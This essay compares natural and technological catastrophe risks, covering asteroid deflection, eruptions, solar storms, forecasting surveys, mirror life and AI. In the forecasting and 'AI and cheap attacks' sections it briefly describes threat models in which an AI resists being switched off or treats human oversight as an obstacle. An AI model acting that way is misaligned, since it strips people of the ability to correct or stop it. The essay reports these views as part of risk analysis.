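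NASA has also tested a way to move an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 meters wide that orbits a larger one. The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimeters per second. Over several decades, a change that small could make an asteroid miss the Earth. The European spacecraft Hera reached Dimorphos in 2026. Greenwood (2026) reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* that Hera found a crater across one entire face and hundreds of loose boulders, and that the asteroid now tumbles wildly. Engineers need such details to predict how another asteroid would respond to a collision.

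No second DART is ready to launch, the planetary scientist Nancy Chabot said in The Washington Times (2026). A NASA official quoted by Michigan Public (2024) said that building a spacecraft, waiting for the right launch date and flying to the target can easily take a decade. When NASA rehearsed an impact threat with other agencies, many participants doubted that anyone would fund a mission to inspect the asteroid until the danger was more certain. For an asteroid of this size, then, a freeze on technology would do little harm, and the greater danger is that people who know what to do won't fund it in time.

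### Would a 10-kilometer asteroid just mean higher taxes?

Deutsch told Patel that a 10-kilometer asteroid would now just mean higher taxes. This is a much bolder claim, since an object of that size probably killed off the dinosaurs.

He is right that people are far safer from such asteroids than their ancestors were, mainly because astronomers have searched for them. The physicist Mark Boslough (2016) wrote that if a 10-kilometer asteroid were on a collision course, astronomers would already have found it. Such asteroids will therefore most likely do no harm in the near future.

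But suppose that tomorrow astronomers found a 10-kilometer asteroid on course to hit Earth. It would have about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. If it had the same density, a collision like DART's would shift its path by less than 100 meters over a century, and it would have to move by thousands of kilometers to miss us. No amount of money could make that method work. People would need nuclear explosives, and probably decades of warning if they wanted to push the asteroid gently enough to keep it in one piece.

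A halted civilization might not get decades of warning before a comet strike. Long-period comets come from the outer solar system, and astronomers usually notice them only as they approach the Sun. The comet Siding Spring passed close to Mars in 2014, 22 months after its discovery. *Orbital Deflection of Comets by Directed Energy* (2019) proposes pushing such comets aside with powerful lasers, which nobody has built, and argues that no other proposed method could reliably deflect them at such short notice.

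Lubin and Cohen (2022), in *Don't Forget To Look Up*, examined an even worse case, in which people discover a 10-kilometer asteroid or comet six months before it hits. They propose breaking it up with waves of spacecraft that would dig into the surface and explode, peeling the object from the outside inward and sending the pieces apart at 5 meters per second. If this happened a month before impact, the pieces would spread by about the diameter of the Earth, and most would miss it. Breaking up the asteroid would take about 330 megatons of nuclear explosives, assuming that only 2.3 percent of the energy went into throwing rock outward, as in an American underground test. At the yield per kilogram of the best existing warheads, those explosives would weigh about 83 tons, which a few very large rockets could carry.

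Lubin and Cohen conclude that people could conceivably do this with existing technology, but the details they give suggest that the technology is less ready than that. Today's most powerful warheads would not survive hitting rock at such speeds, and smaller ones that might survive are too heavy for the energy they release. Spacecraft arriving ahead of the warheads might be able to drill holes for them to enter, but someone would first have to simulate and test this. The nuclear test ban treaty would also be an obstacle to testing a new design.

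So Deutsch's claim is wrong about a large comet discovered late. It is roughly right about a large asteroid with decades of warning, but only if a lot of engineering is allowed in the meantime, which a strict freeze would forbid. In his favor, Lubin and Cohen estimate that something this large hits only about once every 100 million years. It would be odd to reject a thousand-year halt because of a danger with a 1 in 100,000 chance of arriving during it.

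Marks (2022) complains that planetary defence policy neglects these large objects because smaller impacts are much more likely. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* quotes Ord as saying that people handle this existential risk better than any other, although he adds that tools for deflecting asteroids could also aim them at the Earth. He and Marks may both be right, since people don't handle the other existential risks very well.

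### Very large eruptions

Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers happen about once every 17,000 years, according to a recent estimate. They do most of their damage through the weather. Sulfur gas rises into the stratosphere and turns into droplets that block sunlight for months or years, so the ground cools, rainfall drops and crops fail.

Nobody knows how severe this would be. Models of the Toba eruption have given global cooling of 8 to 17°C, while more recent work suggests less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived. Cooling in the higher range would almost certainly push a modern civilization past Bostrom's threshold, but the milder cooling might not. Much smaller eruptions can still cause hunger. Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, and harvests failed in Europe and North America the following summer.

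People can't prevent a large eruption and have no good idea how to learn to, so their existing defence is the food supply. If an eruption cut the world's grain harvest by 30 percent for three years (an invented figure), the total loss would be 90 percent of one normal harvest. The world stores roughly a third of a year's grain and feeds about a third of each harvest to animals. If governments slaughtered most of the livestock early and shared the grain, people would have enough to eat. But governments might well do neither, and countries that still had food would be tempted to ban exports. The poorest importers would starve first.

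That is a failure of planning and cooperation, and more research wouldn't necessarily fix it. Research would matter more in a darker and longer winter. Companies can already grow protein from bacteria without sunlight, but only in small quantities, and learning to feed billions of people this way would take a great deal of invention.

Even a modest eruption can disrupt a connected economy. In 2010 one in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace. Baum cites a study of seven places where an eruption could do outsized damage, including the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips. Such an eruption could cause a bad recession, but it seems unlikely to halve world output for more than a decade.

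### Solar storms

For most of human history, solar storms did nothing worse than light up the sky, but technology has made them much more dangerous. When a cloud of charged particles from the Sun hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, which drives electric currents through long wires. In 1859 the Carrington event, the strongest storm that people have directly measured, disrupted telegraphs. In 1989 a weaker storm cut off power in Quebec for about nine hours.

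Estimates of how often a storm like Carrington's occurs range from once a century to once every 500 years. Stronger ones seem to have struck in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, or about one every 900 years. A Carrington-sized storm today is forecast to cause as much as trillions of dollars in damage, with several years of recovery. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so that damage alone would not meet Bostrom's economic threshold. Baum says that existing studies don't suggest a collapse, but that nobody has studied the question directly. He also says that the effects of a storm like the one in 775 are even less clear. If such a storm destroyed many large transformers at once, some regions might lack reliable electricity for a year or more, and they would soon have trouble pumping water.

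The defences against solar storms are well understood. The cloud from a storm takes more than half a day to reach Earth, which gives operators time to reduce the load on their networks or shut parts of them down. They can also install devices that block the currents and store spare transformers. A civilization could keep doing all this for ten thousand years without learning anything new about the Sun.

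Another danger is that somebody mistakes a natural event for an attack. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American missile-warning radar, and the military at first suspected Soviet jamming. Baum counted seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere prompted a military reaction. Asteroids small enough to be otherwise harmless arrive every few years or decades. Nobody can say how likely such an asteroid is to start a nuclear war, but a halted civilization that kept its missiles would continue to run this risk.

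### Abrupt climate shifts

The return of an ice age would illustrate Deutsch's argument well, but GCRI expects no serious threat from natural climate change for at least several tens of thousands of years because of greenhouse gases. Human-caused warming is a technological risk, and halting invention would not stop it if people kept burning coal.

Natural climate changes can be faster. Ice cores show that temperatures in Greenland jumped by around 10°C within decades about 25 times during the last ice age. The past 10,000 years have been much calmer. Two of the larger disturbances were a cold period about 8,200 years ago that lasted more than a century and a series of droughts about 4,200 years ago. Steinhardt thinks the droughts probably caused famines in many places, but the death toll is unknown. Counting only these two events gives a rate of about 1 in 5,000 a year, though the count depends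 on which changes one considers large enough.

A shift like this would reach Bostrom's threshold only if harvests failed in many regions together and people couldn't adapt. Unlike the effects of an eruption, it could last a century, and stored grain helps for only a year or two. People would have to irrigate, move farms and plant existing crops in new places, all of which they know how to do. They would probably also want to breed crops for conditions that no present variety tolerates. Plant breeding is an old craft, but it produces new knowledge, so a freeze on invention that covered agriculture would make a long drought considerably worse.

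### Whether defences last through a standstill

The rates above imply very different dangers for a short halt and a long one. The table below gives the chance of at least one such event, assuming each rate stays constant.

| Event | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster that kills 15 percent of humanity, at past rates | 5 to 12% | 39 to 74% |
| Solar storm like the one in 1859 | 18 to 63% | 86 to more than 99% |
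| Solar storm like the one in 775 | 11% | 67% |
| Climate shift like those of 8,200 and 4,200 years ago | 2% | 18% |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers | 0.6% | 6% |
| Impact by an object over 140 meters | 0.4 to 0.9% | 4 to 9% |
| Impact by an object over 1 kilometer, ignoring the search so far | 0.01 to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1% |

The first row includes some wars and comes mostly from centuries without modern medicine, so it probably overstates the risk for a civilization that keeps its hospitals running. But it is still the row to worry about, because medical defences are the most likely to stop working. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. Doctors began using penicillin widely in the 1940s, and within about a decade resistant infections were common in hospitals. Since then people have stayed ahead by finding new drugs and using the old ones more carefully. If they stopped looking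 for new ones, careful use would slow the loss of working drugs but probably not prevent it. Viruses also change enough to escape old vaccines.

Asteroids and volcanoes don't adapt to our defences, but the equipment wears out. A warning satellite lasts perhaps a decade or two, and a large transformer several decades. The asteroid catalogue also goes out of date, because small errors in a calculated orbit grow over time and astronomers have to check the orbit again. All this is maintenance rather than invention, but it has to continue as long as the halt does.

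Some defences would become dangerous if maintenance stopped. Suppose people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, a form of the geoengineering that Deutsch favors. The particles fall out within a year or two. If a pandemic or a solar storm grounded the aircraft for long, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly. Survivors of one disaster would then face another, which Baum calls a double catastrophe. A civilization that expects to stop inventing should prefer defences that fail slowly, such as grain stores.

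Skills can disappear as well. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for this in a 2004 paper on Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 8,000 years ago. Over the following millennia its people stopped making bone tools and stopped catching fish with scales, and when Europeans arrived, they found a simpler set of tools than people on the mainland used. Henrich's explanation is that learners try to copy the most skilled person they know and usually do worse, but a few do better by luck or experiment. With more learners, it is more likely that somebody equals or beats the expert. In his model, the average level of a skill changes in each generation by

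−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much the copies vary. The skill declines when this is negative. For a hard skill, with α nine times β, that happens in any population below about 4,500. Tasmania probably had around 4,000 people when Europeans arrived.

Critics doubt that this is what happened. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life and the food available, so they may have dropped techniques that were no longer worth the effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) found that the archaeological and anthropological evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and the complexity of tools. Both objections seem too strong for Tasmania to count as proof.

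The model is still useful for thinking about a halt. The relevant number is how many people practice a particular skill. Eight billion people are far more than enough to preserve any ordinary skill, but perhaps only a few hundred know how to steer a spacecraft into an asteroid. The model also depends on the occasional learner who does better than the teacher, because those improvements make up for copying mistakes. A freeze that punished people for improving a technique would remove that correction.

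Written records and machines that make identical parts help preserve technical knowledge, but they don't always help enough. In the 2000s the American agency that maintains nuclear weapons needed more Fogbank, a material it had last made in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers took years to work out how to make it again. They succeeded because they were free to experiment and a rich government badly wanted the result.

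### Freeze or neglect

New diseases and drug resistance are the clearest reasons to fear a halt in invention. Disease has the worst record of mass death, and because pathogens evolve, maintaining existing defenses well can't replace research. A long climate shift would also be more dangerous without new inventions, but the harm would come more slowly because farmers would have some time to move and adapt. Large comets and very dark volcanic winters are also reasons to fear a halt, but they are so rare that they hardly matter unless it lasts many thousands of years.

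Preparation can prevent much of the damage from solar storms and medium-sized asteroids, and most of the hunger after an eruption. A halted civilization that stored grain, protected its power grid and kept its telescopes working could be safer from these disasters than ours, which still invents constantly but has found only about 40 percent of the asteroids that could destroy a city. But it might lack the will to keep preparing. After 300 years of drills without a bad solar storm, for example, people may decide to sell the spare transformers.

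If a halt exempted medicine and plant breeding, and people paid for maintenance, most of the natural danger it adds would disappear. But some of the most dangerous new knowledge is likely to come from medicine.

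## How likely technology is to cause a catastrophe

Humans have faced natural dangers for about 200,000 years, which is long enough to show that the yearly risk of extinction from them is low. Humans have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years. No invention has caused devastation on the scale Bostrom describes in that time, but the record is too short to rule out a substantial yearly risk.

### What 81 years with nuclear weapons can rule out

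The calculation is the same as for the ceilings on natural risk. If devastation has a constant annual rate *r*, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years is e^(−81r), which is 10 percent when *r* is about 2.8 percent, or 1 in 35 a year. At that rate, devastation within the next century would be 94 percent likely. So our civilization could be in extreme danger and still have reached 2026 without devastation with only moderate luck. The equivalent ceiling for natural extinction, 1 in 87,000 a year, is about 2,500 times lower.

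Suppose someone in 1945 thought the risk of nuclear devastation was equally likely to be 1 percent a year or 0.01 percent a year. After 81 years without it, they should still give the higher rate a 31 percent chance and expect about a 20 percent chance of devastation in the next century. If people had survived with nuclear weapons for 200,000 years, we could rule out the higher rate.

Near misses suggest that the risk has not always been tiny. If Kennedy's reported odds for the Cuban missile crisis were right, that crisis alone added as much risk as a steady rate of 0.5 to 0.9 percent a year over all 81 years. But his odds were a guess, and a war in 1962 might not have killed 15 percent of humanity.

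The record is even less useful for newer technologies. After five years without a disaster, the same test gives a ceiling of 46 percent a year, and a technology that nobody has built yet has no record. The danger also changes as the technology improves. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues add that nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has imagined. They propose that some people write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the odds and the damage separately. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

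### Ord's estimates

Most published figures are the judgments of people who have thought hard about the subject. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and 1 in 6 from all causes. The natural figure is close to the lowest upper bound derived from the survival record. No comparable data exist for human-made risks, so he reviewed the evidence on each. His best guesses were 1 in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

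By these figures, technology is well over a thousand times as dangerous as nature. But AI accounts for 60 percent of Ord's total, and the kind of AI he had in mind did not exist in 2020. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers aren't completely objective and are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. According to *Extinction of the human species*, critics have argued that his figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. However, specialists surveyed in 2008 gave a similar overall figure, a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100.

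In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord explained how his views had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emissions scenarios no longer looked realistic and scientists had become more confident that the climate isn't extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire, and a foundation that had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that these changes didn't alter them.

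### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used a more structured method, asking 169 people to forecast various disasters. Eighty-nine were experts, and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

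The table gives the superforecasters' median answers, which Hadshar and the institute published alongside Ord's estimates. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament. Extinction here includes any fall in population below 5,000, whereas Ord also counts disasters that leave many survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

| Cause | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
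|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 17% |

By a rough sum of the rows, the superforecasters thought the three technologies were about seven times as likely as nature to kill a tenth of humanity, and about 76 times as likely to kill everyone. Their figures for natural extinction add up to about 1 in 1.3 million a year, which agrees well with the fossil evidence. Their total for losing a tenth of humanity is also reasonable, since the curve that Steinhardt fitted to historical disasters would give about 14 percent over the same period.

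A ban on new inventions would leave nuclear weapons in place, and by the superforecasters' estimates they account for more than half of the human-made risk of losing a tenth of humanity. A ban could prevent a larger share of the human-made extinction risk, because about four-fifths of it comes from AI, and in 2022 nearly all of that AI risk came from systems that nobody had built yet.

### Why forecasters and specialists disagree

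The AI specialists in the tournament gave a median 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Their median for AI killing a tenth of humanity was 12 percent. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds even though the institute paid them to persuade each other.

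The two groups' disagreement about how soon advanced AI would arrive explains only a little of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the institute told participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the specialists' rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

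The rest of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do. Skeptics said killing everyone would be extremely hard, millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. They also expected people to defend themselves. The worried participants replied that an AI could use many different means, including pathogens and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. It might also fight attempts to switch it off, or use up resources that people need without caring whether they survive.

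Temperament and selection probably affect the estimates too. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the estimates don't reflect only the evidence about each technology. People who already fear AI are also more likely to choose to study its dangers. Superforecasters' estimates may be too low, because they rely on how often things happened in the past, which is a poor guide to something that has never happened.

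Some of the short-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. But both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and they were about equally accurate across all the questions that could be checked. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship to forecasters' views on long-term risk. The specialists' smaller error on AI progress is a reason to trust them somewhat more on timing, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right about whether AI will kill people.

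### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Their answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still just a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gives a 2 percent chance of such a disaster by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert gives a 10 percent chance, and a 15 percent chance of a disaster that size from any cause.

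*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper that surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, sounds far more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. But according to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed over a million people or cost more than $100 billion. That is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the survey is good evidence that experts expect serious harm soon but provides little evidence of how likely devastation is.

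Estimates of the risk depend as much on who answers as on what the question means. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent on a similar question among people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard. Wording can also change the answers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when researchers asked in two different ways when AI would be able to do all human jobs, the median dates were more than 69 years apart.

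In the 2022 tournament, even excluding people who answered zero, estimates of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. The median of such widely spread estimates isn't a measurement of the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) sensibly tests a range of risks from 0 to 2 percent over the next decade or so, and finds that heavy spending on safety is worthwhile across most of that range.

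The conclusion that human-made extinction risk exceeds natural risk is more reliable than any single estimate. If the superforecasters overestimated human-made risk by a factor of ten, it would still be more than seven times their estimate of natural risk. The ranking would reverse only if they were wrong by a factor of more than 76.

### Nuclear weapons

A technology could be a black ball even if a forecaster gives it a low chance of doing harm. Bostrom's definition of a black ball concerns what happens by default, under institutions like today's, whereas forecasters also consider that people may improve those institutions or never build the technology.

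The main danger from nuclear war is that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. One team of researchers estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Either toll would pass Bostrom's threshold. Another team expects much less smoke and a milder outcome. Ord knows of no scientific account of how a war with present arsenals would kill everyone, but he warns that the arsenals will probably grow.

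It is less clear that nuclear weapons destroy civilization by default. Civilization has survived them so far, which is why Bostrom doesn't count them as a black ball. But they are a very serious danger, and because his hypothesis has no deadline, they could still turn out to be a black ball that takes a long time to do its damage. The superforecasters' estimate of a 4 percent chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 works out to about 0.05 percent a year. At that rate, a catastrophe would become more likely than not only after about 1,300 years. At 1 percent a year, the chance would reach 50 percent in 70 years and 99 percent in less than five centuries. We can't tell from the record since 1945 which of these rates is closer to the truth.

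### Engineered pathogens

Ord's 3.3 percent for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Part of the gap comes from his broader definition, but most of it must be real disagreement. *Extinction of the human species* cites researchers who consider it extremely unlikely that an engineered pathogen would kill everyone. Devastation short of extinction is much easier to imagine. An engineered disease could disrupt essential supplies, as a natural one could, or spread to most of humanity before anyone has symptoms.

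Covid-19 may have been a disaster of this kind on a smaller scale. Ord says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. By his count, the pandemic may have killed more than 25 million people, or about 0.3 percent of humanity. A pandemic would have to be about 50 times as deadly to reach Bostrom's threshold.

AI is making some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack easier to get. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments fail. Carpenter and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Language models made little difference in that exercise, but it used the much weaker models of 2024 or before. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would still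 need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to produce something far worse than existing diseases.

A simple, published recipe for a pathogen that could kill a billion people would be a black ball of the "easy nukes" kind. Nobody has publicly shown that such a recipe exists. Biotechnology is already a serious danger, and it seems to be the field most likely to produce such a recipe.

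### Mirror life

Biologists have identified one possible invention, mirror bacteria, that fits Bostrom's definition better than any existing weapon. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Natural life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

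Living things defend themselves largely by recognizing the shapes of molecules, so many of their defenses might not work on mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that these bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and also the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria. Only a few existing antibiotics would affect them. People could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for themselves, but not for all the crops and wild species at risk.

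In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries described these dangers in *Science* and in a long accompanying technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Research groups funded by the European Union, the United States and China were working toward mirror life as recently as 2019. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying now, and that experts think creating mirror life would take another 10 to 30 years.

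Deciding where to stop research on mirror life is harder. Mirror molecules can't reproduce on their own, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* calls their risks low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. But biologists have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. If both succeed, somebody could combine their work to make mirror life. Some scientists would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a debate that year in which Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines of this sort instead of sweeping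 rules. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reports that researchers may have found a way to detect mirror life, which would make such a line easier to enforce.

If the scientists are right, mirror bacteria would be a black ball even in a world without terrorists, because they could escape accidentally. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 laboratories kept them and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each year. An escape within a century would be more than 99 percent likely, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The bacteria might not find enough food outside a laboratory, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them, but some simple nutrients have no handedness and might sustain them.

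Giving up mirror life would sacrifice very little. WHO foresees few benefits, and chemists could probably make the useful molecules without it. People learned of the danger through research, years before anyone could build the organism. The example fits both Deutsch's argument for continued inquiry and Bostrom's case for giving up particular inventions.

### AI and cheap attacks

AI might be a black ball in two ways. It might make existing kinds of attack so cheap and easy that a few malicious people could devastate civilization, or people might lose control of the AI.

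The best recent evidence on cheap attacks comes from computer security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network that the British government institute had built. The network took five months to make and, unlike earlier tests, had no deliberate weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at a median cost of $168, and its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

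The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. In separate tests on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult class. The fact that the institute tested models without safeguards is only partly reassuring, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. The AI Security Institute found that in its tests such models trailed the leading ones by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it cautions that they may not match the most recent advances as quickly.

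Cheaper cyberattacks have not brought devastation so far, and the damage is far below Bostrom's economic threshold, a loss of half of world output. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expects these losses to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly. Even if worldwide losses were 100 times that amount, they would total $7 trillion, while world output is more than $100 trillion. Most cybercriminals want money, which they can't collect from a ruined economy. A group that wanted to cause ruin might attack power and water systems instead, and losses from ordinary cybercrime are a poor guide to how much damage such a group could do.

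The panel does expect serious accidents and attacks. Its median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Civilization would easily survive a disaster of that size, so on present evidence AI hacking is a serious danger but not a black ball.

Losing control of AI could be much worse. A system that plans better than people do, and whose goals differ from theirs, might treat human oversight as an obstacle and change the world in ways people couldn't survive. If this is what usually happens when a civilization builds such a system without first learning how to align its goals with people's, then advanced AI is a black ball. Some specialists believe this and others consider it far-fetched. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 doesn't settle whether AI is a black ball, because it accounts for the chance that people will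 solve the alignment problem in time.

### The case that no black ball exists

Skeptics can point out that nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilization, and that mirror life, which might, doesn't exist. Existing engineered pathogens and AI have not caused devastation, and the forms that might do so are partly guesswork.

The idea is also hard to test. If a feared technology does no harm, its critics can always say that precautions saved everyone. If nobody builds a mirror bacterium, for example, nobody will know for certain whether the warning was right. This is a fair complaint, but it applies to any danger that people avoid. Nobody can prove that a technology is a black ball without suffering the disaster, so researchers have to look for evidence in smaller questions they can study without making anything alive, such as how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

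A long run of harmless inventions might seem to favor the skeptics. Whether it does depends on what they believed at the start. Suppose that people have made 1,000 important inventions, none of them a black ball, and will make 1,000 more. Someone who began with no idea what fraction of the balls are black, and treated every fraction as equally likely, should expect at least one black ball among the next 1,000 with a probability of

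1,000 / 2,001 ≈ 50 percent

Someone who began with a 50 percent belief that the urn contains no black balls should now put the chance at only 0.05 percent, because 1,000 safe draws are exactly what one would expect from an urn with no black balls.

But most past inventions, such as windmills and telephones, were poor tests because they could not have destroyed civilization. If only ten inventions so far have been powerful enough to count, and ten more of that kind are coming, the same optimist should put the chance at about 4 percent. A skeptic can reasonably think that no black ball exists, but the historical record is too short to justify much confidence in that view. Even if there are none, the weapons people already have are a danger. The superforecasters thought these weapons were about four times as likely as natural disease to kill a tenth of humanity this century.

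## Whether new knowledge removes more danger than it adds

Deutsch agrees with Bostrom that an invention could end civilization. He brought up Bostrom's urn metaphor himself in a conversation with Patel and said the next ball might be the black one. But he thinks the metaphor is a bad picture of progress, because every white ball people draw reduces the number of black balls left in the urn.

Deutsch's claim makes sense only if a ball can change color before anyone draws it. In a real urn, taking out a white ball would leave all the black ones in place and make the next draw slightly more dangerous. But a pathogen that would have ruined a medieval civilization might be a nuisance to one that can quickly make a vaccine. Nielsen came to a similar view. He once thought that whether a simple recipe for mass destruction was possible depended only on the laws of physics and existing technology.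 He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history, such as which antibodies people's immune systems can make.

New knowledge can also make existing inventions more dangerous. An attack on the power grid does more harm to a city that pumps its water with electricity than to a town with wells. So Deutsch needs the stronger claim that new knowledge makes more inventions safer than it makes more dangerous. His evidence is that people have become safer throughout the history of civilization, but his main examples are plagues and asteroids. Bostrom agrees that knowledge can remove natural dangers like these, but disagrees with Deutsch about whether it also removes the dangers it creates.

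### Why destruction may stay cheaper than defense

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that defense will keep up with offense. His objection, as Patel put it to Deutsch, is that destroying things costs much less than building them. On Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen asked what the world would look like if anyone could destroy a city with a nuclear weapon for $50,000. He thought such a world might be more stable than people expect, but he could easily imagine it collapsing.

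Nuclear weapons have become much cheaper since the Manhattan Project, which shows how cheap destruction can become once the hard research is done. Nielsen cites an estimate that the B83, a much later American bomb, cost $4.9 million in 1996, including its development. That is about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power in 2023 dollars. A private buyer couldn't get one at that price, because the estimate is for a government that already has the factories and the plutonium.

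On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen recalled once guessing, half joking, that civilization had 700 or 800 years left. If that is an average, the yearly risk is about 0.13 percent. He has said that he isn't pessimistic about any particular year, but that a low yearly chance of a major war adds up. He expects such a war to leave survivors living in small, violent, feudal societies, perhaps for good. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people had escaped feudalism before, Cowen replied that around 1500 the world had many partly independent regions and few of them made much progress.

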